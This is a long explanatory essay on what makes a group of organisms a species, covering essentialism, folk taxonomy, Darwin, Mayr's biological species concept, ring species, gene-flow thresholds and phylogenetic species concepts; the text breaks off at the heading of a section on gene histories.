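# Species Pluralism and the Question "Same Species?"

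## The idea of a species before Darwin, and what Darwin changed

A species is a kind of living thing, such as the human being, the domestic dog or the turkey vulture, and biologists use it as the basic unit when they classify life. Conservation laws protect animals and plants by species, field guides list them by species, and evolutionary biologists study how one species becomes two. Biologists have not settled what makes a group of organisms a species. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Species*, they offer more than twenty definitions, none of them fringe.

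The disagreement seldom comes up in everyday life. If someone points to two animals and asks whether they are the same species, a farmer, a child and a zoologist will nearly always give the same answer. They would agree, for example, that two robins on a lawn are the same species and that a robin and a crow are not. The question is easy because living things come in clumps with gaps between them. Wilson (2021), in *Continuing After Species*, calls these clumps "phenomenological species", the philosopher Kim Sterelny's term for clusters of organisms that people can recognise and later recognise again. Nobody could write a bird guide without such clusters. The term implies that the clusters exist but leaves open what produces them.

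### The older idea

Before Darwin, European naturalists' idea of a species combined five claims that few people had reason to separate: members of a species look alike; they breed true, so that acorns from an oak grow into oaks; they produce fertile young with one another but not with outsiders; they share an inner nature that makes them look and behave as they do; and they descend from stock that God created separately.

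The terms "genus" and "species" are the Latin for Aristotle's *genos* and *eidos*. He defined a species by the feature that distinguishes it from the rest of its genus, so that a human being is the animal that reasons. John Ray, the leading English naturalist of the seventeenth century, held that differences between plants mark a species if they persist when the plants grow from seed. In eighteenth-century France, the Comte de Buffon judged species by whether their offspring were fertile. He counted the horse and the donkey as two species, though they are alike, because the mule is sterile, and two very unlike dogs as one species because their puppies can breed. Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish botanist whose two-part Latin names biologists still use, counted as many species as God had created forms in the beginning. These tests picked out the same groups for most familiar animals, so it hardly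 mattered which one a naturalist used.

Historians dispute how far these men were essentialists. Essentialism about species is the view that all members of a species, and nothing else, share some property that explains the species' typical traits, as gold's atomic structure explains its melting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, species had been the standard example of kinds with essences since Aristotle, and essentialism made sense to anyone who thought that God had given each species an eternal nature. Even Linnaeus, by the same account, never managed to find the essences.

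ISKO's *Species*, an encyclopedia article from the International Society for Knowledge Organization, rejects a large part of this history. Aristotle left no explicit classification of animals or plants. He used *genos* and *eidos* at many levels, wherever he wanted to divide a group, and what he called a sparrow is now considered a whole family of birds with many species. Renaissance botanists and zoologists do not seem to have taken their terms directly from his logic. Linnaeus did once, in 1751, compare his ranks to the philosophers' series of genera and species, but he also compared them to a series of territories starting with the kingdom and a series of army units running from the legion to the soldier, to illustrate what a ladder of ranks is. In 2006 the historian Mary Winsor went further, arguing that the ornithologist Ernst Mayr had constructed the story of an essentialist age from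 1953 onwards, with contributions from the zoologist Arthur Cain and the philosopher David Hull.

The critics seem right to doubt that Linnaeus's ranks came from Aristotle's logic, since so little connects the two. That doesn't settle whether naturalists believed in hidden natures. A botanist can sort plants by eye, with no theory of essences, and still assume like everyone else that something inside an oak makes it an oak. The best evidence that people assume this comes from anthropology and psychology.

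### How people sort animals without zoology

In 1928, on his first expedition, Mayr collected birds in the Arfak Mountains of western New Guinea. Local hunters shot many of them for him, and he recorded their name for each bird beside the Latin one. In a much later interview with the Academy of Achievement, he said the hunters had 136 names for 137 species, with two drab green warblers sharing a name. *A Tenderfoot Explorer in New Guinea*, his earlier account of the trip in Natural History, gives no tally but reports that almost every species had its own name and that the hunters told apart some species that professional systematists had confused. In the 1960s Jared Diamond reported a similar, nearly perfect match between local names and species for the vertebrates known to the Fore people elsewhere on the island.

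This famous number is a little less reliable than it sounds. Once Mayr had learned the names, he used them to send the hunters out for particular birds, so the names helped select the collection he then compared with them.

Eugene Hunn, an anthropologist and keen birdwatcher, worked more systematically. *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom* (Hunn 1975) describes his nine months among Tzeltal-speaking Maya farmers in highland Chiapas, Mexico. For each animal, he paired the Tzeltal name an informant gave with the Latin name that he or a museum specialist gave. Six people supplied most of the information, and up to seventy others corroborated it. Hunn identified 563 Tzeltal groups of animals and measured their mismatch with scientific groups on an index from 0, where every Tzeltal group coincides with some scientific group, to 1. The mammals scored 0.07, and the birds scored lower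 still in a first calculation. The Tzeltal live mainly off plants, yet they label 158 categories of birds, most of which have no known cultural importance, so usefulness does not explain such care.

Hunn's method makes the match look closer than it is in two ways. He counted a Tzeltal group as a perfect fit if it coincided with a scientific group of any rank, so a name for a whole genus of mice scored as well as a name for one species. He also scored the pooled knowledge of his informants, which he attributed to a hypothetical "omniscient informant". This informant distinguishes five kinds of robin, although no actual informant recognised all five.

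Elsewhere, folk names match species less closely. *The "Hidden Diversity" of Medicinal Plants in Northeastern Brazil* compares 165 plant names from markets with botanists' species. Across the whole region, only 25 per cent of the names stood for one species each, and the 165 names covered 459 species. Within the state of Pernambuco, the share with a one-to-one match rose to 64 per cent. Zulu names for frogs correspond to genera or families, according to *Folk taxonomy and indigenous names for frogs in Zululand, South Africa*. There can also be more names than species. *Ethnotaxonomy of birds by the inhabitants of Pedra Branca Village* lists 139 common names for 117 species in one Brazilian village. Folk names seem to fit zoology best for large, conspicuous animals in one place. Mayr called the groups that people notice in those conditions "nondimensional species" because they live side by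 side at one place and time, where even an untrained observer can see the gaps between them.

That last point comes from Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, which builds on the work of the anthropologist Brent Berlin. In 1966 Berlin and his colleagues had expected no necessary correspondence between folk and scientific groups, but Hunn records that by 1974 Berlin thought the two systems fundamentally alike. Berlin described five nested ranks that recur in folk classifications: the kingdom (animal, plant), the life form (bird, tree), the generic rank (robin, oak), the folk-specific rank (white oak) and the folk-varietal rank (swamp white oak). Atran calls the generic rank the "generic species". He argues that ordinary people have little use for the biologist's distinction between genus and species because most of the conspicuous animals and trees in any one place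 are the only local members of their genus.

Atran and his colleagues then tested whether the rank affects how people reason. They told 12 Itzaj Maya from the Guatemalan rainforest and 21 people raised in Michigan that every member of some group had a property, such as susceptibility to an invented disease. They asked whether all, few or no members of a wider group had it too. Each participant answered more than fifty such questions. When the wider group was a generic species, as when moving from red squirrels to squirrels, the Itzaj answered "all" 49 per cent of the time. They gave that answer much less often when moving from a generic species to a higher group, such as from squirrels to mammals. The Michigan participants showed nearly the same pattern.

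The Michigan result is surprising because other studies suggest that American students pay little attention to individual species. On a nature walk in one study, they had no name but "tree" for 75 per cent of the species they saw, and earlier experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found that American students think most readily in terms of trees and fish, which are one rank higher. Yet people who cannot tell a beech from an elm still expect beeches and elms each to have their own biological properties. Atran explains this by proposing that people assume each species has a hidden essence. In his account, they suppose that something in tigers makes them grow large, striped and carnivorous, so they regard even a three-legged albino cub that purrs as by nature a large, striped animal that roars. The samples are small, though, and the questions measured how far people generalise, which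 is only indirect evidence of what they think lies inside the animal.

Frank Keil's experiments with children, published in 1989, bear on that more directly. Keil told children a story about doctors who dyed a raccoon's fur black, bleached a white stripe down its back and gave it a sac of smelly stuff, until it looked just like a skunk. Children of kindergarten age tended to call the result a skunk, but most children a few years older insisted that it was still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder, children of every age accepted that it was now a bird feeder. By the middle of childhood, then, Keil's subjects thought that changing the appearance of an animal, unlike that of a coffeepot, could not change what kind of thing it was.

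### Darwin on species and varieties

Three years before *On the Origin of Species*, naturalists already disagreed about which part of the traditional idea of a species should define it. Charles Darwin had been comparing their definitions, and in his letter *To J. D. Hooker* of 24 December 1856 he told his friend, the botanist Joseph Hooker, that it was "really laughable to see what different ideas are prominent" among them. For some, resemblance was everything and descent counted for little. For others, resemblance seemed to count for nothing and creation was the main idea. Some took descent as the key. Some thought sterility an unfailing test, while others thought it useless. Darwin believed the disagreement came "from trying to define the undefinable".

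Naturalists distinguished species from varieties, the lesser forms within a species, such as the breeds of domestic pigeon. On the theory of separate creation, the two differ in kind because God made the species and ordinary causes later produced the varieties. In the *Origin* (1859), Darwin looked for a process that distinguishes species from varieties and found none.

Sterility was the obvious test for telling species from varieties. Ray and Buffon had held that crosses between species give sterile offspring and crosses between varieties give fertile ones. Darwin's chapter on hybrids is largely a collection of counterexamples. Two German botanists, Joseph Kölreuter and Karl von Gärtner, had devoted years to crossing plants, and they reached opposite conclusions about some of the same pairs. In ten cases where Kölreuter found two supposed species quite fertile together, he kept the rule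 intact by ranking them as varieties. Sterility also comes in every degree, and it can depend on which plant supplies the pollen. Pollen from one species of the garden flower *Mirabilis* easily fertilizes another, but Kölreuter tried the reverse cross more than two hundred times over eight years and failed every time. Darwin concluded that "neither sterility nor fertility affords a clear distinction between species and varieties".

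Darwin's critics could reply that he had many examples of fertile crosses between species but few of sterile crosses between varieties. His ally Thomas Huxley objected that nobody had yet seen a new "physiological species" arise, meaning a form separated from its relatives by sterility. Queen's University's *Hybrid Sterility* describes Darwin's search for an answer. Gärtner had crossed mulleins and found that varieties of the same colour were more fertile together than varieties of different colours. Darwin told Hooker that no experiment could matter more to his theory, because if Gärtner was right, new physiological species were arising. Darwin wanted to repeat the crosses but could not get the plants, and he eventually entrusted the work to another botanist, John Scott. Darwin and Huxley continued to disagree.

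Darwin's account of how species arise also has no special step that turns a variety into a species. Suppose a pigeon fancier likes birds with slightly longer beaks and breeds from those, generation after generation. The flock becomes more different from its parent stock until a wide gap separates them. Natural selection does the same without a fancier, and the better-adapted groups widen the gap by driving the intermediate forms to extinction. Divergence and extinction produce both slight varieties and well-marked species, which differ in degree. Darwin wrote that naturalists gave the term species "arbitrarily" and "for the sake of convenience" to a set of individuals that closely resemble each other.

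Scholars still argue over what Darwin meant by this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as doubting that "species" names a distinct rank in nature, but not that the groups themselves are real. That reading fits his remark that the classification of living things into groups within groups is "evidently not arbitrary like the grouping of the stars in constellations".

Darwin's position sounds contradictory only because the word "species" is used in several ways. A species taxon is a particular species, such as *Homo sapiens*. The species category is the class of all species taxa. A species concept is a definition of what makes a group of organisms a species, for instance that its members interbreed with each other and not with outsiders. A delimitation criterion is the evidence or test that a taxonomist uses to separate one species from another. On this reading, Darwin accepted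 the taxa but doubted the category. Similarly, someone can accept that the Alps and the Chilterns exist but deny that there is a natural boundary between mountains and hills.

People confuse the concept with the criterion more often than anything else on that list. Many biologists accept that interbreeding makes a species, but according to ISKO, hardly any of them check whether two living specimens interbreed. They mostly work with preserved museum specimens and compare their bodies or DNA. These biologists treat likeness only as evidence of interbreeding. A colleague who thought that likeness itself made the specimens one species could run the same test while holding a different concept.

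The distinction also clarifies the scope of Darwin's chapter on hybrids. The chapter shows that sterility fails as a criterion for reproducing the lists of species naturalists already had. Naturalists could still adopt interbreeding as the concept and correct the lists to fit, roughly as Kölreuter had done and as proponents of the biological species concept later did on a larger scale.

### The case against essences

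After Darwin, biologists gave up the idea that species were created separately. The idea that each species has a hidden nature was harder to give up, perhaps because it belongs to common sense as much as to theology. David Hull set out the standard case against it in 1965, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his argument step by step.

A species' essence would have to be something that every member has for as long as the species lasts, and that no other species ever has. Such a trait is logically possible, but evolutionary theory makes it very unlikely. Suppose biologists found a genetic trait that every living tiger has. Mutation, the reshuffling of genes in reproduction, or the chance loss of genes from a population could still produce a tiger without it, and one such tiger would show that the trait was never essential. The trait would also have to be unique to tigers,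 but related species share many traits because they inherit the same genes and ways of developing from their common ancestors. Unrelated species that face similar pressures can also evolve similar traits, as primates and pandas both evolved opposable thumbs.

Hull added an argument from vagueness. Most species form gradually, so no principled line separates the last generation of the old species from the first generation of the new one. Hull held that essences require sharp boundaries, and concluded that species have no essences. This is the weaker of his two arguments, because a defender of essences could allow that essences have blurred edges too. His argument from universality and uniqueness does not assume that essences require sharp boundaries.

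In 1980 the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that biologists no longer need essences to explain variation within a species. An essentialist explains an odd tiger by saying that something interfered with the tiger essence as the animal developed. Geneticists explain the variation in a population by the frequencies of its genes and the forces that change those frequencies, without treating one form as the true nature of the species and the rest as deviations.

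Some philosophers still think that a species is defined by an inner nature. Michael Devitt argued in 2008 that biologists appeal to such natures whenever they explain why zebras have stripes, since the explanation has to mention something inside a zebra. His critics agree that it does, but reply that the mechanism that produces stripes in zebra embryos also operates in cats and other mammals, and that some zebras lack it. They conclude that ancestry, not this mechanism, determines which animals are zebras. The reply seems sound, and it implies that Aristotle's "rational animal" fails as a definition of humans, although it describes most of us. A human being born without the power of reason is still human, because membership in *Homo sapiens* depends on belonging to a lineage, a chain of populations linked by ancestry and descent.

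Without creation and essence, the remaining marks of a species are resemblance, breeding true and fertile offspring, which common descent now connects. These features usually go together because animals that interbreed share genes, inherit the same ways of developing and face much the same conditions, and so come to look alike. But these causes can be interrupted or act at different speeds. A caterpillar and a butterfly look nothing alike but may be the same animal at two ages. Similar birds on two distant islands may never have the chance to interbreed, so a taxonomist has only their looks to go by and no rule for how much difference is enough to separate them. ISKO reports that when biologists test whether animals from different populations can breed, they often find barriers between groups that nobody had been able to tell apart by looking. Biologists call such groups cryptic species.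 Two animals, one from each group, would count as the same species if judged by appearance but not if judged by breeding.

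## Species as groups that interbreed

Most biologists who judge species by breeding use a definition that Ernst Mayr published in 1942. It describes species as "groups of actually or potentially interbreeding natural populations", each "reproductively isolated from other such groups" (quoted in de Queiroz 2005, *Ernst Mayr and the Modern Concept of Species*). Mayr later dropped the words "actually or potentially", as in his 1996 paper *What is a Species, and What is Not?* Both versions are called the biological species concept. In 2005 de Queiroz thought it was perhaps still the most widely adopted definition, though less popular than it had been twenty or thirty years earlier.

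### The parts of the definition

To interbreed, in this sense, animals have to do more than mate. Their young must survive and be fertile.

The definition concerns populations because a test on individuals would give absurd results. Two male robins cannot have young together, and many animals die before they breed. Mayr points out that an individual who never reproduces still belongs to its population because it comes from the same gene pool, the stock of genes that the population's members mix and pass on. Linnaeus had already reasoned this way when he withdrew the separate species name he had given the female mallard, although she looks very unlike the male. Conversely, one mating between a wolf and a coyote does not make wolves and coyotes one species.

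Mayr included "potentially" for populations that never meet, such as birds of the same kind on two islands. He thought such populations already have, or lack, the traits that would prevent interbreeding, but that nobody can see those traits at work until the populations meet. Cutting the word changed little, since he still wanted to know whether separated populations would interbreed if they met in nature. David Hull had questioned the idea of potential interbreeding in 1965. The doubt, as de Queiroz puts it, is that organisms that could interbreed but never do may not belong to one reproductive community.

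The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, who wrote *Speciation* (2004) with H. Allen Orr, explains the term "reproductively isolated" in *More on species. Part 1* (2011), a post on his blog, Why Evolution Is True. Isolating barriers are genetically based traits that stop organisms from exchanging genes with members of other species. A mountain range does not count, however well it separates two populations, because the barrier has to be a trait of the organisms.

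Some barriers act before mating. Two species may live in different habitats, breed at different times, depend on different pollinators or respond only to courtship from their own kind. Endler (2005), reviewing *Speciation*, praises Coyne and Orr for dividing the barriers that act later into two sorts. Between mating and fertilisation, pollen from one species may fail to grow down into the flower of another, or a female that has mated with males of two species may favour sperm from her own. After fertilisation, the hybrid may die early, be sterile like nearly all mules, or fail to find food or a mate.

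These barriers rarely evolve in order to keep species apart. Suppose a mountain range divides a population and each half adapts to its own side. After long enough, the two sets of genes may no longer work together in one body, so that any hybrid is sterile. Coyne and Orr regard nearly all barriers as by-products of such changes. Mayr agreed that barriers arise as by-products, but he also wrote as if species had a purpose. He imagined a world without species, in which every creature could breed with those most like it, and argued that mating would keep breaking up combinations of genes that suited particular conditions. He concluded that species protect those combinations. The biologist Hugh Paterson objected that natural selection favours what helps individuals, not what helps their species. His objection counts against the idea that species have a protective purpose, but not against the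 definition, because a barrier can separate two groups even if it didn't evolve to do so.

### Why kinds stay distinct where they meet

Coyne and Orr adopt a slightly modified version of Mayr's definition because they want to explain why organisms fall into the separate groups that make a bird guide possible. The geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had posed the same problem in 1937.

Coyne's post *More on species part 2* (2011), on Why Evolution Is True, argues that if two related groups reproduce sexually, live in the same place and still differ in many genes, something must be preventing them from mixing. If they mated freely and their hybrids thrived, each generation would mix their genes further, and eventually the place would contain one variable population. His example is a pair of sticklebacks, small fish that share lakes in British Columbia. One form feeds near the bottom and the other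 in open water. They interbreed in the wild, but the hybrids forage less efficiently than either parent form and leave few offspring.

Part of this argument is true by definition. Coyne counts any disadvantage of the hybrids as a form of reproductive isolation, so whatever keeps two interbreeding groups distinct will qualify as a barrier. No pair of groups living side by side could then be a counterexample. The argument is still useful because it turns a vague question about the origin of species into the question of how particular barriers arise, which people can investigate. Coyne observes that even opponents of the definition study such barriers. Kerry Shaw, who prefers a definition based on ancestry, studies the mating songs and body-surface chemicals that keep species of Hawaiian cricket from hybridising.

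That is evidence about how to study the formation of species. It does not establish that interbreeding is what makes a group a species, and Coyne does not claim that it does. He holds that there are several species problems, that different concepts suit different purposes, and that Mayr's concept is the best for studying how species form. He and Orr also concede, in a passage that American Scientist quotes in its review, that "we lack the rigorous studies needed to convince skeptics that nature is discontinuous".

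### Four hard cases

Many organisms reproduce without mating. A bacterium divides in two, though it may also pick up genes by other routes. Mayr accepted that his definition does not apply to such organisms. In his view they don't need isolating barriers, because no mating threatens to break up their genes. De Queiroz describes two responses. Some biologists conclude that asexual organisms do not form species. Others think that natural selection or some other process sets the limits of their species. Taxonomists still give them Latin species names. Coyne regards it as unresolved whether bacteria fall into distinct clusters, but he says that if they do, reproductive isolation has nothing to do with it. That would affect his own explanation, because something other than barriers to mating could then produce distinct clusters.

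Populations that never meet are a more common difficulty. Elk and red deer live in different areas, so nobody can observe whether they would exchange genes. Breeding such populations in a zoo is only a one-way test, according to Why Evolution Is True. If the hybrids die or are sterile, as with Indian and African elephants, the parents are almost certainly separate species. Fertile hybrids prove little, because confinement may break down barriers that would hold in the wild.

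Mayr's solution was to infer an isolated population's status from related populations whose status is known. A taxonomist measures how much the species among them differ and judges the isolated population by that standard. Mayr denied that this made likeness the definition of a species, and borrowed a comparison from the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson: identical twins look alike because they are twins, but looking alike is not what makes them twins. The comparison is fair, but the standard is unreliable because, as Mayr himself says, appearance and reproductive isolation often evolve at different speeds. For example, what one researcher had taken for a single species of the microbe *Paramecium* turned out to be fourteen.

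There may also be no single fact for the taxonomist to infer, because whether two populations would merge can depend on where they met. The stickleback hybrids do badly because of the food in those lakes, and they might do well in a lake with other food.

Extinct forms raise the same problem across time, since an animal and its ancestor from a million years earlier could never have met. Palaeontologists can look for distinct clusters among fossils from one place and period, as they would among living animals, but not along a lineage that changes slowly without splitting. Hull found no principled place to draw a line in such a lineage, and Mayr admitted that nobody had found a criterion for dividing one into species.

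The remaining problem is that some sexual species that live together hybridise regularly and stay distinct, although the definition should work best for such organisms. Mayr cites a pair of oaks and a pair of birches that have apparently exchanged genes for millions of years without fusing, and wolves and coyotes that have crossed in the south of the wolf's former range. Such cases led him in 1970 to revise his account of isolating barriers, requiring them to prevent only the complete fusion of two populations rather than every cross. Coyne and Orr likewise require isolation that is "substantial but not necessarily complete".

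Coyne thinks that biologists exaggerate the difficulty. Much of the evidence for hybridising plants came from the DNA of chloroplasts and mitochondria, small structures inside the cell with their own genes, and this DNA crosses between species far more readily than the DNA in the nucleus. That was a good reply to the earlier studies, but later evidence covers whole genomes. Mallet (2020) reports in *Alternative views of biological species* that gene flow between two African mosquitoes, *Anopheles gambiae* and *Anopheles arabiensis*, has affected about 98 per cent of the genome, although they are not each other's closest relatives. Buffon took the mule's sterility as proof that the horse and the donkey are two species, but mules occasionally have offspring.

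Mallet concludes that biologists should leave isolation out of the definition of species and treat it as one cause of separate species. He would count two populations as separate species if they can live in the same place and remain distinct in many independently inherited genes, whatever keeps them distinct and however many other genes pass between them. This differs little from Mayr's revised view, since both depend on whether the populations fuse, and Mallet suspects that Mayr and Dobzhansky had always meant something similar. A geneticist can apply Mallet's test to DNA samples without measuring any barrier, but, like the original definition, it works directly only where the populations meet.

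### Chains and rings

Being the same species is a transitive relation. If A is the same species as B, and B is the same species as C, then A is the same species as C. This must hold in any classification that puts each population into exactly one species. But the ability to interbreed is not transitive. In a long chain of populations, each may be able to interbreed with its neighbours even though the populations at the two ends cannot interbreed with each other.

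Take four populations, A, B, C and D, in a row of valleys. Each crosses freely with its neighbours, and populations two valleys apart can still cross, but A and D cannot. Now apply two rules that seem to express Mayr's idea:

1. Populations that can interbreed are the same species.
2. Populations that cannot interbreed are different species.

Rule 1 implies that A is the same species as B, B as C, and C as D, so by transitivity A is the same species as D. But rule 2 implies that A and D are different species, so at least one rule must be rejected.

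If a taxonomist gives up rule 2 and counts populations as one species whenever a chain of interbreeding connects them, all four valleys hold a single species, although A and D cannot breed with each other. Whether A and D are the same species then also depends on their neighbours. If a disease killed every animal in B and C, A and D would become two species without any change in either.

If the taxonomist gives up rule 1, they can cut the chain after A, after B or after C. Each cut separates A from D and leaves only populations that can interbreed on each side. But each also separates neighbours that interbreed freely, and nothing about who can breed with whom gives a reason to prefer one cut over the others. The taxonomist could instead recognise two overlapping species, ABC and BCD, but then "same species" would no longer be transitive, and a museum curator would not know which species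 to file a specimen of B under.

Mayr's wording favours lumping, because genes from A can reach D through B and C over many generations, so no part of the chain is isolated from the rest. But if the row of valleys curved round until A and D lived side by side, the two would share the same ground and stay distinct, as robins and crows do. Coyne and Orr want the definition to explain exactly this distinctness, yet lumping would still make A and D one species. A reader commenting under Coyne's first post concludes instead that the question "one species or two?" has no answer for some sets of populations.

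Biologists call such a case a ring species. In *A novel approach for finding ring species*, Irwin (2012) describes it as two forms that coexist in one region while a long chain of interbreeding populations connects them around a barrier. The best-known examples are the herring gulls around the Arctic, the *Ensatina* salamanders around California's Central Valley and the greenish warblers around the Tibetan Plateau.

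The evidence on the warblers has changed several times. Irwin, Bensch and Price (2001), in *Speciation in a ring*, reported that an eastern and a western form meet in central Siberia without interbreeding. Irwin, Bensch and colleagues (2005), in *Speciation by Distance in a Ring Species*, found gradual genetic change through the southern populations that connect the two forms, and took this as the strongest evidence yet that distance alone can divide a species while genes continue to flow. Alcaide, Scordato and colleagues (2014), in *Genomic divergence in a ring species complex*, cast doubt on that history using markers from across the genome, which suggested that the populations had spent periods apart and come back into contact. In response, Coyne argued in *There are no ring species* (2014), a post on Why Evolution Is True, that no good example remains, since the gulls and salamanders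 had already been ruled out.

The salamander populations were also separated in the past. *Predictors for reproductive isolation in a ring species complex following genetic and ecological divergence* divides them into 20 genetically distinct populations, most of which now meet in zones of renewed contact, with a few gaps around the ring. The gull complex contains more than 20 named forms. According to *Introgressive hybridization and the evolutionary history of the herring gull complex*, it was long the classic example of a ring species, and Mayr proposed that the gulls spread around the Arctic from the region of the Aral and Caspian Seas. Irwin, Bensch and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution and Dispersal of Large Haploblocks in a Superspecies*, write that all recognised ring species show signs of past division followed by contact.

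Coyne is therefore right if a ring species must have split while genes flowed without interruption around the whole ring. But the logical problem requires only that neighbours interbreed now and the ends do not, and the warblers still come close to that. Irwin and colleagues compared 257 birds at about a million points in the genome. In the south-west of the ring, they found every mixture of northern and southern genes, the result of many generations of crossing. In central Siberia, the birds fell into two sharply separate genetic clusters. Of 93 birds from the area where these clusters meet, one had recent mixed ancestry, as the offspring of a hybrid and an eastern bird. Irwin and colleagues still call the complex a ring species, and they count its two ends as separate species where they meet.

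### How much gene flow is too much

That one bird shows that "cannot interbreed" is too strong a description even of the populations at the ends of the ring. If free crossing makes two populations one species but a few successful crosses do not, a taxonomist has to decide how much crossing is enough.

There is no natural point in the growth of reproductive barriers at which to draw a line between species. In the simplest model that Mallet describes, two separated populations accumulate incompatible mutations at a steady rate, and their ability to produce successful hybrids declines exponentially. If each incompatibility left hybrids with 90 per cent of their previous chance of success, ten would reduce it to about 35 per cent and fifty to about half of one per cent. In other models the decline speeds up as incompatibilities accumulate, but compatibility never reaches zero in any of them.

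Gene flow also varies between parts of the genome and by direction. Irwin and colleagues examined twelve large stretches of the warbler genome, each on a different chromosome. Half of the 69 eastern birds carried the western version of one to three stretches, but none carried a western version on the Z chromosome, one of the two sex chromosomes in birds. Genes flowed only from west to east, since no western bird showed signs of eastern ancestry from this contact. A taxonomist who wanted to set a threshold for gene flow would have to choose which genes to count, in which direction and over what period, as well as the number itself.

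A defender of the biological species concept can reply that a threshold of zero, unlike 5 or 10 per cent, is not arbitrary, because it separates some gene flow from none. Mayr, as Mallet reads him, regarded a species as fully formed only when successful gene flow had stopped. A threshold of zero also solves the problem of transitivity, because if some of A's genes reach B, and some of those go on to reach C, then some of A's genes reach C. Transitivity fails with a higher threshold. If the requirement is 5 per cent, and 20 per cent of genes get through at each of two borders, both pairs of neighbours pass but the two end populations do not, because 20 per cent of 20 per cent is 4 per cent.

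A threshold of exactly zero lumps whole chains together and merges species that almost everyone wants to keep apart. Horses and donkeys would be one species because a few mules are fertile. Wolves and coyotes would also be merged, as would the two mosquitoes and the two Siberian warblers. A threshold near zero avoids most of these mergers, and it probably leaves fewer pairs in dispute than one set at 10 or 20 per cent would. But someone still has to decide what counts as near zero, and whether one mixed bird in 93 qualifies.

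## Species as branches of the family tree and as occupants of a niche

Mayr's definition leaves taxonomists to decide how much two populations can interbreed and still count as separate species. From about 1980, some taxonomists tried to avoid that question by dropping interbreeding from the definition and classifying populations by their history. Their phylogenetic species concept has a diagnosability version and a monophyly version, which often pick out different groups.

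### The smallest group that people can tell apart

The ornithologist Joel Cracraft gave the best-known wording of the diagnosability version in 1983. He defined a species as the "smallest diagnosable cluster of individual organisms" that has "a parental pattern of ancestry and descent", as quoted in *Species delimitation based on diagnosis and monophyly* (Gutiérrez and Garbino, 2018). A cluster is diagnosable if all its members share a trait, or combination of traits, that no organism outside it has. Without the requirement of parental ancestry and descent, drakes and female ducks could count as two species because they are easy to tell apart.

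Suppose lizards live on three neighbouring hills, one of grey rock, one of brown and one of black, and every adult matches its own hill's rock. In each generation a few lizards wander to another hill and have healthy, fertile young there. Birds soon eat any lizard that stands out against the rock, so the foreign colours disappear, but the wanderers' other genes survive in the young that match. The lizards are one species under Mayr's definition, because nearly all genes pass between the hills, but three under Cracraft's, because each population has a fixed, inherited colour that the others lack.

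Zink and Davis (1999), in *New perspectives on the nature of species*, argue that the ability to interbreed is a poor guide to kinship. Populations inherit this ability from their common ancestor and lose it at different times, so a population may still interbreed with a distant relative but not with a closer one. Their example is the fox sparrow of North America, which ornithologists had divided into 18 subspecies and four plumage groups. Mitochondrial DNA confirmed the four groups, but it also indicated that two groups with a prominent hybrid zone between them are not each other's closest relatives. Uniting only those two as a species would leave out a closer relative of at least one of them.

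The argument depends on having the right tree. Mitochondrial DNA passes easily between species, so its history may differ from the history of the sparrows themselves.

Critics also doubt that the search for diagnosable groups has a sensible stopping point. John Avise and Martin Ball suggested in 1990 that, with enough DNA, almost every individual would be diagnosable. Among 72 sparrows from a single plumage group, for instance, there were 20 distinguishable versions of the mitochondrial DNA. Zink and Davis reply that the concept applies to whole populations, not to arbitrary sets of individuals. This rules out species with one member but still allows a separate species in every valley. Gutiérrez and Garbino, who study mammals and are sympathetic to phylogenetic concepts, agree with the critics here. They point out that no species is uniform across its range, so a taxonomist can always diagnose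 some populations within it.

Small samples make this worse. Suppose 80 per cent of the deer in one region have dark tails and 20 per cent in another do. A zoologist with two skins from each region has a 41 per cent chance of getting two dark tails from the first and two pale ones from the second, which would look like a fixed difference. Gutiérrez and Garbino blame this sort of evidence, more than the concept, for a disputed reclassification of hoofed mammals that recognised many new species, some on extremely small samples.

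Diagnosis by visible traits resembles the older morphological species concept, which defines a species as a group of organisms that are alike in form and differ in form from others. The concept is now used mainly for identification. Birdwatchers use it with field guides, curators use it to sort museum specimens, and palaeontologists often have to rely on it because most fossils preserve only form. Ekanayaka, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *Species evolution*, describe two ways in which it goes wrong, with fungi mainly in mind. First, it misses cryptic species. The fruit flies *Drosophila pseudoobscura* and *Drosophila persimilis* were thought to be one species until researchers found that they were reproductively isolated in laboratory cultures. Small differences in their wings and genitals were noticed only later. Second, organisms with the same genes can grow into different shapes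 in different habitats, so taxonomists have sometimes given one species several names.

### The smallest branch with its own ancestor

The botanist Brent Mishler and others developed the monophyly version in the 1980s. A group is monophyletic if it consists of an ancestor and all of that ancestor's descendants, so that a single cut would remove it from the family tree. On this version, a species is the smallest monophyletic group that deserves a name. The evidence for such a group is a new trait that arose in its ancestor, not one inherited from earlier ancestors. Hair is evidence that mammals form a branch, but the lack of hair is no evidence that frogs and fish do, because their distant ancestors lacked it too.

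As long as lizards wander between the hills, none of the three populations strictly qualifies as a branch, because each has some ancestors from elsewhere. Suppose that a flood cuts the hills off from one another, that the lizards' common ancestors were a mixture of grey and brown, and that black arose later, on the black hill. The black lizards' colour is then evidence that they share an ancestor of their own. The grey and brown lizards have only the old colours, which the birds sorted onto different hills, so a grey lizard may be no more closely related to other grey lizards than to brown ones. There is also no evidence that the grey and brown lizards together form a branch, because the ancestor they share may also be the ancestor of the black ones.

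The black lizards are therefore a species, and the rest belong to no species. Zink and Davis describe a similar case and report that some supporters of monophyly call such a remainder a "metaspecies". The name doesn't remove the difficulty, because the writer of a field guide still has to call the grey lizards something, and a person who asks whether a grey lizard and a brown one are the same species would hardly expect to hear that neither belongs to one. Supporters could reply that leaving a remainder is an honest admission of ignorance, and that the remainder will shrink as the isolated populations acquire new traits.

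When a small population splits from a widespread one, naming it as a species is likely to leave a remainder, a group that excludes some descendants of its common ancestor. The brocket deer of the Mérida mountains in Venezuela had their own species name, *Mazama bricenii*, for decades. According to Gutiérrez and Garbino, DNA showed that these deer form a branch within another species, *Mazama rufina*. Naming them as a separate species would make the rest of *Mazama rufina* a remainder. Habitat models also suggested that the Mérida deer have not been isolated for long, if at all. Gutiérrez and Garbino treat all these deer as *Mazama rufina* and prefer a combined concept that requires a species to be both monophyletic and diagnosable. Fewer groups meet both requirements than meet either one, but Gutiérrez and Garbino concede that even the combined concept does not settle where to draw the line.

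### Delimiting species from gene histories

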